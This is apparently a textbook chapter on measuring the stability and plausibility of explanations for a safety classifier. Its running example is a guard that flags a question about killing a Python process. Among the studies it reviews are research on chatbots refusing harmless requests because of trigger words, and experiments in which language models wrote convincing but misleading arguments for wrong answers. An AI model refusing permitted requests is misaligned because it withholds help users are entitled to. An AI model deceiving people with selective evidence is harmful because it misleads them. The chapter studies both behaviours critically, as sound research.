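A fidelity test checks one explanation of one decision. A developer who reads hundreds of explanations also needs to know how much they depend on incidental details, such as the phrasing of a message or randomness in the explanation method. Suppose a second programmer types "What command kills a frozen Python process?" The guard scores this message 0.88, close to the 0.90 it gave "How do I kill a Python process that hangs?", and flags it too. The three words with the highest attributions were "kill", "process" and "hangs" in the original message, and are "kills", "process" and "frozen" in the new one. Whether the explanation has changed depends on how one compares the words.

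### Measures of change

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two sets share by the number of different words in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two explanations share one word ("process") out of five if spelling must match exactly, an overlap of 0.2. If "kill" and "kills" count as the same word, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. If "hangs" and "frozen" also match as synonyms, it is 3/3 = 1.0. An overlap of 0.2 is slightly lower than the average for two random sets of three words from the nine-word original, which is about 0.23. Yet a programmer would say that the explanation had not changed. A stability score for reworded text is therefore hard to interpret unless the matching rule is reported with it.

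Rank correlation uses the order of all the words instead of a top few. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. If "kill" stays first among three words while the other two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Someone still has to decide that "frozen" corresponds to "hangs", and a word with no counterpart, such as "command", has no second rank. In a long message, most of the ranking consists of words that hardly matter, and their order can change without consequence.

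A third measure is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, over all changes δ up to a chosen size

Here E(x) is the list of attributions and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If an input change of size 0.05 moves the attributions of "kill" and "hangs" from 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.44 and 0.18, the explanation moves by √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, so the ratio is 2. If another change of the same size moves the explanation by 0.30, the ratio is 6, and L is at least 6. A lower L is better, whereas higher is better for the other two measures. L suits images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Words can't be changed slightly in this way, so researchers add noise to the numbers that represent each word, which produces inputs that match no real text.

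As in the randomisation tests, the measures can give conflicting results. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compared attributions for about 70,000 images before and after changes such as rotation and compression. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, GradCAM's rankings barely changed, with a correlation of about 0.93, but its 100 highest values had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.31. The paper reports correlations on a scale where 0.5 means no relation, so its 0.60 for integrated gradients is an ordinary correlation of about 0.21.

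### Pairs with different decisions

"How can I stop a hung Python process?" is a request for the same help, but the guard scores it 0.08 and allows it. The reasons for allowing one message should differ from the reasons for flagging another, so this pair can't be used to test whether the explanations are stable. It does show that the guard is inconsistent, which the developer should record separately.

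Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore compare explanations only where the model's prediction stays the same, and they report how many pairs meet this condition. They found that most earlier toolkits did not enforce it. Without it, up to 99% of the pairs in their tests would have contained explanations of different predictions.

That figure comes from unfavourable settings. On two of the three datasets, the classifiers had not been trained on the dataset's categories, so their predictions were easy to change. On ImageNet, which they had been trained on, they kept the same prediction for 63% of the pairs. The exact percentages are doubtful, because the highest rates listed for the five types of change average only about 41%, which is incompatible with an ImageNet average of 63%. But even a changed prediction in a third of the pairs would be far too many to ignore.

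An unchanged label may not be enough either, because the guard's score can fall from 0.90 to 0.55 while the message stays flagged. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a stricter condition but have not tested it. A developer could require the two scores to be within 0.05 of each other, so 0.90 and 0.88 would pass.

The tone of a question can change a model's decision. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a medical model that could answer yes when asked casually whether an image showed a big heart, but no when asked the same question in formal clinical language. The paper traces these flips to an internal feature that responds to how formal a question is. An explanation that stayed the same across such a flip would leave out its cause.

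It therefore makes sense to measure the decision's stability before looking at any explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used 50 rewordings of an income-prediction prompt to check whether Llama 3.3 70B kept the same decision boundary. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026), a company paper, reports the share of ten rewordings that produce the most common answer. The average across 50 factual questions was 44% for a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the disagreement came from the wording, not random sampling. A guard with two verdicts cannot score below 50% on this measure, so 60% would be a poor result.

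The rewordings also need to be comparable. A guard tested by swapping one word will look more stable than one tested on completely rewritten messages. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) use a language model to rate how strong each change is, and then compare explanations at equal strength. They find that changes to the input generally affect models more than changes to the models' written reasoning, and conclude that models can be compared fairly only within one type of change.

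### Why an explanation changes

An explanation can change because the model decided differently, because it reached the same decision by another route, or because the explanation method is noisy. Comparing explanations only when the decisions match rules out the first cause. Repeated runs on an unchanged message help tell the other two apart.

The developer can start by running the guard and the explanation method several times on the original message. If the guard's score is 0.90 every time but the top words vary, the variation comes from the explanation method. LIME and sampled Shapley values are prone to this because they test a random selection of deletions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) notes that averaging several explanations reduces the variation but takes a lot of computing. If one explanation needs 500 runs of the guard, averaging 20 explanations needs 10,000. Plain gradients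 and attention weights involve no random selection, so their results should agree almost exactly across runs.

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, ran a method similar to LIME ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" The standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The test used only one prompt, and the models are now old. The models also wrote a new text for each altered prompt, so some of the variation may come from differences in those texts rather than from which words were deleted.

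Repeated runs on the same message provide a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. If explanations overlap by 0.9 on average across repeated runs but by only 0.5 across rewordings that lead to the same decision, the wording has an effect beyond noise. If they also overlap by only 0.5 across repeated runs, there is no evidence that the wording matters.

If rewording a text changes its explanation, the change could come from the model or from the explanation method. In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to separate these two sources, using three small text classifiers, including BERT, and three attribution methods that use only a model's output probabilities. They first added noise to the numbers that represent the words, so the noise passed through the model. They also tested unchanged text with noise added to the output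 probabilities, which affected only the attribution method. The word rankings changed more as the input noise grew, but remained stable under the output noise. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model was probably the main source of instability.

This may well be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. If every altered version of a text gets the same output noise, the noise only shifts and rescales the probabilities, so the ranking of the words wouldn't change even if the method had serious faults. The correlations stayed flat even when the noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1. That would be hard to explain if each version had received different noise.

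When rewording a message changes the explanation, a deletion test can help show whether the guard relied on a different word or the explanation is wrong. Suppose the top word is "kill" for the original message and "frozen" for the reworded one. If deleting "kills" from the reworded message lowers its score to 0.30 while deleting "frozen" barely changes it, the guard probably relied on the same word both times and the second explanation is wrong. If only deleting "frozen" lowers the score, the guard relied on a different word and the change in explanation is correct. As in other deletion tests, damaged text and backup words can make the results misleading.

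### Paraphrases and word attributions

Much of the direct evidence on text comes from small or old models. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT and two related models, each with at most 125 million parameters, on film reviews. They computed approximate Shapley values for each word, replaced about a fifth of the words with dictionary synonyms, and recomputed the values.

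The stability score is the average cosine similarity between the attributions of different reviews with the same label. After synonym replacement, BERT's score fell by 10–14%. On short film-review sentences, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant difference in a comparison of 200 samples (p = 0.021).

This is only indirect evidence of instability, because Sakib and colleagues did not compare each review with its own paraphrase. One positive review may praise the acting and another the music, so their attributions should differ even if the method is stable. This may be why the scores were so low even before rewording. The published algorithm also has no step for removing reviews whose prediction changed. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning of a text, for example by replacing "kill" with "slay" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

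Dehghani and colleagues added a single token to the end of each of ten prompts and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the important words before and after the change. The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, which is low for such a small change. But the study does not give the overlap for repeated runs on the unchanged prompts, so some of the difference between the word sets may be noise. It also did not require the models' outputs to stay the same.

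The size of the highlighted unit also affects stability. When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased unsafe conversations, their method's choice of turns worsened much more than its choice of passages.

### Prompts that repeat themselves

Repetition makes attributions harder to interpret. A guard's instructions may state the same rule twice, and a long conversation may quote earlier messages. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) duplicated, paraphrased or reordered whole instructions, passages and questions in prompts, rather than single words. They compared attributions only where the model's output stayed the same.

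Attention looked stable on 20 question-answering prompts, with an average overlap of 0.88 between the top five parts before and after the change. A separate test used 30 prompts and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Removing the parts that attention ranked highest reduced the likelihood of the answer less, on average, than removing the parts it ranked lowest, although the results varied widely. The paper's explanation is that attention spreads credit over all the copies, so the list of top parts stays much the same without identifying what the answer depended on.

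Deleting one part at a time had the highest rank correlation, 0.81. In one example, however, it assigned 92% of the credit to the question, because a model cannot answer a question that has been deleted. This is correct but does not help anyone find which passage supplied the answer.

Sengupta and colleagues propose to credit each part only with the information that the rest of the prompt does not contain:

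credit for part i = I(output; part i | all other parts)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With this formula, repeating a rule cannot inflate its importance. But if a prompt contains two identical copies of a rule, each copy adds nothing to the other, so both get zero credit even if the decision depended on the rule. Deletion tests had the same problem with the earlier message about murdering a battery.

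The proposed method had a rank correlation of only 0.31. The paper defends this as a deliberate shift of credit away from copies, and low stability can be appropriate when the prompt has changed in a way that matters. But the experiments do not show that the method is better. In the GPT-2 test, it gave the same results as deleting one part at a time.

### Self-explanations across runs and prompts

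A model's explanations can vary between runs even when its verdicts do not. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged each of 100 answers true or false five times, with settings meant to minimise randomness. Its verdicts were identical in all five runs, but its explanations often cited different facts (*CLEV* does not report how often).

When a guard model gives different reasons for the same verdict across runs, the reasons may all be good ones, since several facts can support one verdict. But an auditor normally sees only one of them. If the explanation cites the word "kill" in one run and the risk of disabling a computer system in the next, seeing only one gives her a false impression of certainty. Asking for five explanations would at least show her how much the reasons vary.

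Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested the effect of the prompt on a larger scale. On ten datasets, three models decided whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera in two shops' catalogues. The models also scored how much each field, such as the camera's price or model name, contributed to the decision. One prompt gave plain instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples.

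Teofili and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the field rankings produced under different prompts. The correlation between two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Overall results varied by less than 5% across five repetitions, so chance is unlikely to explain such low averages. Individual explanations could still have changed between repetitions without moving the average much.

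Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because Teofili and colleagues describe no step for excluding records on which the decision itself changed. The worked examples also contained sample explanations, which a model might imitate. The disagreement in another of their comparisons is harder to justify. They asked the models to score whole fields and also the individual words in them, then averaged the word scores for each field. The two resulting rankings of fields were often nearly uncorrelated. An auditor could therefore get a different account of the same decision by asking for more detail.

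Irrelevant wording can also affect what newer models report about themselves. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. A system rejected every submission for a new reason, so none of the 200 runs succeeded. With each action, the models rated their own strain from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as resetting their internal state to a neutral baseline, though it did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, more than after a neutral status check.

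Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to rate only their progress on the task. These ratings describe a reported state, not the reasons for a safety decision, so they are only suggestive evidence about refusals. Szeider also allows that the wording may have changed something inside the models that the ratings then reported accurately. Explanations other than the reasons written for users also vary between runs and setups. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that scores for labels of internal features depend heavily on how researchers produce and test the labels.

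### Stable but wrong

Explanation methods can be too stable. A method that always highlights the first word is an obvious example, but real methods can have the same fault in less obvious ways. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) cites work in which some explanation methods were so stable that they missed how a model behaved near a particular input. GradCAM's rankings are similarly steady because it computes a coarse grid and enlarges it to the size of the image, which hides small changes whether or not they matter to the model.

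A model can also become more consistent by settling on a wrong answer. Before Flouro and Chadwick compressed their small model, its answer for the largest planet varied between Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. After compression, it named the sun in six of ten rewordings of the question.

Agreement between two explanation methods is stronger evidence than the stability of one. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) treats such agreement as a good criterion for trust, provided each method is robust by itself. Even then, the two methods may agree because they share a bias.

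Companies have an incentive to prefer explanations that look stable. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that users may take unstable explanations as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system. But the instability may come from the model rather than the explanation method. Suppose the guard relies on "kill" in questions that begin "How do I" and on "frozen" in questions that begin "What command". A developer who chose the most stable method would then reject the one that revealed this fault.

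Averaging can also hide this fault. Averaging over repeated runs on one message is safe if the guard's score stays the same, because it removes only the method's noise. But averaging over the two reworded messages would give "kill" and "frozen" equal credit, which would be wrong for both messages.

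## How plausibility is measured and where it fails

An explanation can stay the same every time a message is reworded and still highlight words that nobody would accept as evidence of harm. To check for this, researchers either ask people to rate the explanation or measure how much it overlaps with a reference highlight.

### Asking people

Reviewers' ratings depend heavily on what they are asked. Asking whether the word "kill" justifies flagging a text for violence measures plausibility, while asking whether the word was probably the reason for the flag only collects guesses about the guard model. Some researchers instead ask whether an explanation makes the decision or answer more convincing, which measures persuasion.

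Plausibility ratings also depend on who gives them. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where technical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Someone who has never programmed might likewise accept "kill" in a programming question as evidence of violence. The paper recommends considering raters' expertise when collecting and judging their ratings.

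Many researchers collect no ratings. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method using only individual examples, and only one in five tested it with users. The review also reports the criticism that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect over ones that describe the model more accurately.

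### Overlap with a reference highlight

Once annotators have marked the evidence in a set of messages, a program can score any number of explanations without asking anyone again. One common score is intersection over union, which is the Jaccard index from the stability tests under another name. Another is token F1. If A is the set of words in the explanation and B the set in the reference highlight, then:

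precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a guard flags "I will kill you tonight". The reference highlight is "kill" and "you", and the explanation highlights "kill" and "tonight". The highlights share one of three distinct words, so their intersection over union is 1/3. Half of the explanation's words are in the reference, and half of the reference words are in the explanation, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

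For a single message, F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the intersection over union, so the two measures always rank explanations in the same order. The rankings can differ once researchers set a pass mark. A common version, IOU F1, counts a highlight as a match only if its intersection over union with a reference highlight is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from the number of matches. The explanation above would get no credit. Neither would "kill" alone, which scores exactly 0.5, but "kill you tonight" would pass with 2/3, so the pass mark here favors a highlight that adds a word not in the reference.

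Attributions score every word, and turning them into a highlight requires a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) considers every cut-off, so none has to be chosen. Suppose the reference highlight is "kill" and "you", and the attributions rank the words "kill", "tonight", "you", "will", "I". Precision is 1 at "kill" and 2/3 at "you", and the average of the two, 0.83, is the area by a common method of calculation. This is much more lenient than the intersection over union for the top two words, which is 1/3, because AUPRC gives credit for ranking "you" third. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that are in the reference, so longer reference highlights make every method look better.

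Counting "tonight" as an error is debatable, since it makes the threat more specific and another annotator might have marked it. A reference highlight can also leave out a real signal that the experts do not know about.

### Accurate models in HateXplain

An early benchmark, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), shows how much the choice of measure matters. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, collected using lists of hateful and abusive terms. The team tried out 621 crowd workers and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label counted. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers then marked the words or phrases that could justify it. They marked an average of about 5.5 words per post, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23.

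The three most common content words in the highlights for each class appear in 30% of hateful posts and 47% of offensive posts. A fixed list of slurs, the textual counterpart of the edge detector, would therefore match many of the reference highlights.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers, some with an extra objective that pushed the attention weights towards the human highlights. They computed explanations from attention and from LIME, the method based on random deletions. The table shows the results for a recurrent network and BERT.

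| Model and source of explanation | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 |
| Recurrent, LIME | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent with human highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| Recurrent with human highlights, LIME | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 |
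| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| BERT with human highlights, attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 |
| BERT with human highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 |

The paper concludes that the most accurate models do not do well on plausibility. The IOU F1 scores support this, since all four BERT rows are below all four recurrent ones, but the token F1 scores do not. Ordinary BERT with attention reaches a token F1 of 0.497, almost as high as the best recurrent result, and even the lowest BERT score is above that of the ordinary recurrent network. BERT may highlight many of the right words but too few complete phrases to pass the 0.5 IOU threshold.

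In the recurrent network, training on human highlights raised the AUPRC of attention from 0.643 to 0.841, but that of LIME only from 0.650 to 0.685. LIME measures how the output changes when words are removed, so the classifier's use of the words probably changed much less than its attention map did. The attention map became far more plausible, but the comprehensiveness of its highlights, a measure of fidelity, rose only from 0.278 to 0.281.

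Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, try to avoid this by leaving the explanation out of the training objective. They train the classifier on full texts and also on the human highlights alone, rewarding it for responding more strongly to the highlighted words than to random words from the same text. If this works, explanations become more plausible because the model relies on better evidence. The method can reduce accuracy somewhat, though Resck and colleagues report that the loss was usually small.

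### A bad explanation or a bad reason

A low plausibility score can mean either that the explanation misdescribes the model or that it accurately describes the model's poor reasons. Researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's fidelity.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrate the problem using a model simple enough that its correct explanation is known. Their linear model recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results. The explanation lists these products, so it is exact. To test plausibility, they checked whether the pixel with the largest product fell within a box around the digit, and it did for every image.

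They then changed the weights for one pixel in the top left corner so that it added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's answers did not change, so its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was still exact, but its plausibility fell from 100% to 0% because the corner pixel now had the highest value. The list of products still correctly describes how the model computes the winning score, though one could object that an explanation of the model's choice should ignore the corner because it never affects which digit wins.

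In a second experiment, they altered photographs in ways people cannot see, which raised an untrained image network's accuracy from 0.1% on the originals to almost 100%. The network was responding to patterns that mean nothing to a person, so any faithful explanation of its answers would have to look wrong.

### Four combinations

A developer who has measured both properties can use them together. The table sorts the possible results, with the invented guard as the example.

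| Fidelity | Plausibility | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The guard flags "I will kill you tonight" and highlights "kill" and "you". Deleting them clears the message. | Use the explanation for this decision, and test the guard on other messages. |
| High | Low | The guard flags the Python question and highlights "kill". Deleting it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30. | Keep the explanation and repair the guard. |
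| Low | High | The guard flags the threat and highlights "kill" and "you". Deleting them changes nothing, but deleting "tonight" clears the message. | Withdraw the explanation and look for other messages that "tonight" triggers. |
| Low | Low | The guard flags the threat and highlights "will". Deleting it changes nothing. | Replace the explanation method before judging the guard. |

The running example belongs in the second row. The guard scored a similar question with "stop" at only 0.08, so broken English is less likely to have caused the fall from 0.90 to 0.30. A developer who judged explanations only by plausibility might switch to a method that highlights something more sensible without fixing the guard's fault. Nauta and colleagues cite the view that it is unethical to optimise an explanation so that it hides a model's undesirable properties.

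The case in the third row is the hardest to notice because nothing looks wrong. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, warn that it often occurs when a separate text-generating model imitates a classifier to explain it. In one of their tasks, the classifier detects offensive memes but cannot generate text. Nobody knows its reasons, so they had to train the explaining model on explanations written by people. Without further safeguards, such a model learns to give the reasons a person would give, which may not be the classifier's.

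In the last row, we can't learn anything about the guard from the low plausibility. Wang and Wang similarly call the plausibility score uncertain when a model has poor reasons and its explanation is also unfaithful. Such an explanation might look sensible or absurd by chance.

### What false refusals show

Safety researchers have used implausible attributions most clearly in studying why chatbots refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal*, from September 2026, traces many of these refusals to stock phrases in safety training data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version, every response to a harmful request began with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. The other version kept only the reason.

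The model trained with refusal statements fully complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% for the model trained without them. On one set of harmful requests, both models complied in 2% of cases. On another, the model trained without the statements complied in 6% of cases and the other model in 2%, so removing the statements reduced safety only slightly, if at all.

To see what the models were responding to, the researchers replaced one token at a time with a neutral blank and measured the effect on the start of the reply. They sorted the attributions for 79 safe XSTest prompts by hand. For the model trained with refusal statements, attributions centred on risky words in 48 prompts (61%), on meaningless parts of the text in 24 (30%) and on meaningful content in 7 (9%). For the model trained without refusal statements, they centred on meaningful content in 78 of the 79.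 Results were similar on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The percentages make the fidelity of these attributions look more certain than it is. The researchers measured the change in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its first token, rather than the change in the probability of refusing. Removing a word could make the model less sure how to phrase a refusal without making it more likely to help. The sorting into meaningful and risky was also a human judgment of plausibility.

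A further experiment tested the link between words and refusals directly. The researchers chose five words, including "kill", and trained a separate model for each. In each model's training data, only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing the chosen word began with a refusal statement. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each word. Compliance with "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% in the "shoot" model but was 88% or 90% in the others. "Steal" and "drug" showed the same pattern with smaller drops. For "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three requests. Compliance with "money" requests fell in all five models, so most of that drop had another cause. The experiment supports the explanation that models learn to connect refusals with particular words, but the effect varies a lot between words.

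Highlights of a user's prompt could not have revealed every fault, because one lay in the training data. When the researchers began each reason with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, compliance with the safe XSTest prompts was still only 44%, so almost any fixed opening seems to cause much of the problem.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Explanations of false refusals should look implausible, but experiments on persuasion show that language models can easily make a wrong answer look convincing. The experiments used exam or common-sense questions rather than safety decisions. Still, a moderator reading a guard model's written reason for a flag is in a similar position to someone judging those answers.

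Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, chose 500 wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones and told three language models to convince an audience that these answers were definitely correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing each answer was, using 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Comparing the three models, all of which are now old, is risky because the workers apparently rated the same answers each time, yet the starting averages differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any model's explanations raised the average.

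The workers also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 on average for factual correctness. An argument for a wrong answer can consist almost entirely of true statements if it omits the facts that count against it. Another model, used to detect persuasion tactics, found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations of these questions. A guard could similarly write that "kill" refers to ending a life, which is true in most contexts, without mentioning Python.

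*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) also tested arguments against an answer. The researchers took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, each with one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) and compared them with earlier ratings made without arguments.

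Arguments in favour of an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the others, but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is so obvious after all. Correct answers were still rated well above wrong ones, but the gap shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the others. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect on correct answers, lowering their ratings by more than a point. Overlap scores treat people's sense of what is plausible as a fixed standard, but it can change after they read a few sentences.

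People who rely on an answer's explanation may be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants 40 exam questions each, with a written explanation for every answer, 10 of which were correct and 30 wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In about 65% of cases they relied on the explanation, and their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

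Part of this contrast is to be expected, because people who know a subject are more likely to rely on their knowledge and to spot a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so they cannot say how much trust the explanations added. Participants tended to trust wrong answers most when they had a neutral tone and citations or statistics, and usually trusted them less when they used flattery or emotional appeals. An explanation should not be rated as more faithful because it reads as if an expert wrote it.

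Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group without explanations. They gave 125 secondary-school graduates problems that most of them could not solve, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The study had five groups of 25, and participants who saw explanations also said whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

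| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues describe the reasoning and the one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a milder criticism, because both increased acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a four-point difference could also be due to chance. Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, though this result also needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

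The helpfulness ratings are the most relevant to fidelity. Participants found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and R1's own reasoning the least helpful. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so their high rating cannot come from special knowledge of how R1 produced the answer. R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, and participants may have rated it lowest because it was harder to follow.

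### Why plausibility still matters

People have to be able to use an explanation. A list of thousands of internal activations might describe a guard's decision accurately, but the programmer could not use it to reword her question. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. It suggests that language models could translate these explanations into ordinary language, though the translations would need checking because they might omit or invent causes. It also suggests treating a model's written reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, which fits the better results with arguments for and against.

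People also use plausibility judgments to notice bad cues. A deletion test can show that "kill" drives the guard's score, but recognizing this as a fault requires some knowledge of computing. Wang and Wang regard finding such mismatches between a model and human knowledge as the purpose of explanations, because doing so helps developers debug the model. Without plausibility judgments, the researchers who studied false refusals would have had no reason to separate risky words from meaningful ones.

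### Whether plausibility can be evidence of fidelity

Plausibility can be weak evidence of fidelity if the developer already has good reason to think that the guard relies on sensible evidence. For example, she might have found that it correctly separates hundreds of matched pairs, such as a threat to kill a person and a request to kill a process. Faithful explanations of this guard should usually be plausible, so if a method's explanations keep highlighting "will" and "the", the method is probably faulty.

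A plausible explanation is stronger evidence of fidelity when an unfaithful method would be less likely to produce one. Suppose a faithful method would highlight plausible words in 90% of this guard's decisions, and the developer thinks her method is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful. If an unfaithful method would pick words at random and look plausible 10% of the time, one plausible highlight raises the probability that her method is faithful from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%. If an unfaithful method would instead highlight words from a fixed list of violent words and look plausible 85% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51%. Written explanations are closer to the second case because language models can produce sensible reasons for almost any answer.

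If the guard is faulty, a plausible highlight can be evidence against fidelity. When the guard usually relies on words such as "tonight", a faithful method might look plausible in only 10% of its decisions, while the fixed list would still look plausible in 85%. A plausible highlight would then lower the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.85), or about 11%. The developer usually asks for an explanation because she does not know whether her guard is faulty, and until she does, she cannot tell whether a plausible highlight is evidence for or against fidelity.

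## Contested and incomplete domain knowledge

A developer needs a standard to judge whether a highlight is plausible, but many safety decisions have no settled one. Sometimes informed people disagree about which words are evidence of harm, and sometimes nobody yet knows what the evidence looks like. A developer can handle disagreement by recording who marked which words. If the knowledge is missing, she needs new evidence about the harm itself.

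Contested knowledge and incomplete knowledge can look identical in a set of annotations. Suppose two annotators mark nothing in a message, while a third marks an ordinary-looking number because she recognises it as a coded insult. If the other two also mark it after she explains the code, they had only lacked knowledge. If they understand the code but still reject the number as evidence, perhaps because many people use it innocently, they disagree with her about what the number shows.

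### What a majority highlight hides

Three annotators read the threat "I will kill you tonight". One marks "kill" and "you", another "kill" and "tonight", and the third only "you". The guard's explanation highlights "kill" and "tonight". Its token F1, the overlap score that combines precision and recall, is 0.5 against the first annotator, 1.0 against the second and 0 against the third.

Majority voting keeps "kill" and "you", the words that at least two of the three annotators marked. The explanation scores 0.5 against this majority highlight, which hides that it matches one annotator perfectly and another not at all. Very different errors can also get the same score. An explanation that highlighted "kill" and "will" would get 0.5 too, although nobody marked "will".

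One alternative is the union, which keeps every word that anyone marked. An explanation that highlights "kill" and "tonight" scores 0.8 against the union, and one that highlights "kill" and "will" scores 0.4. Another alternative is a graded highlight, which scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it: two thirds for "kill" and "you", one third for "tonight" and zero for the rest. It shows how many annotators marked a word but not which ones. It also can't distinguish weak evidence that one annotator happened to include from strong evidence, such as a coded insult, that only one annotator understood.

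### Disagreement in hate speech data

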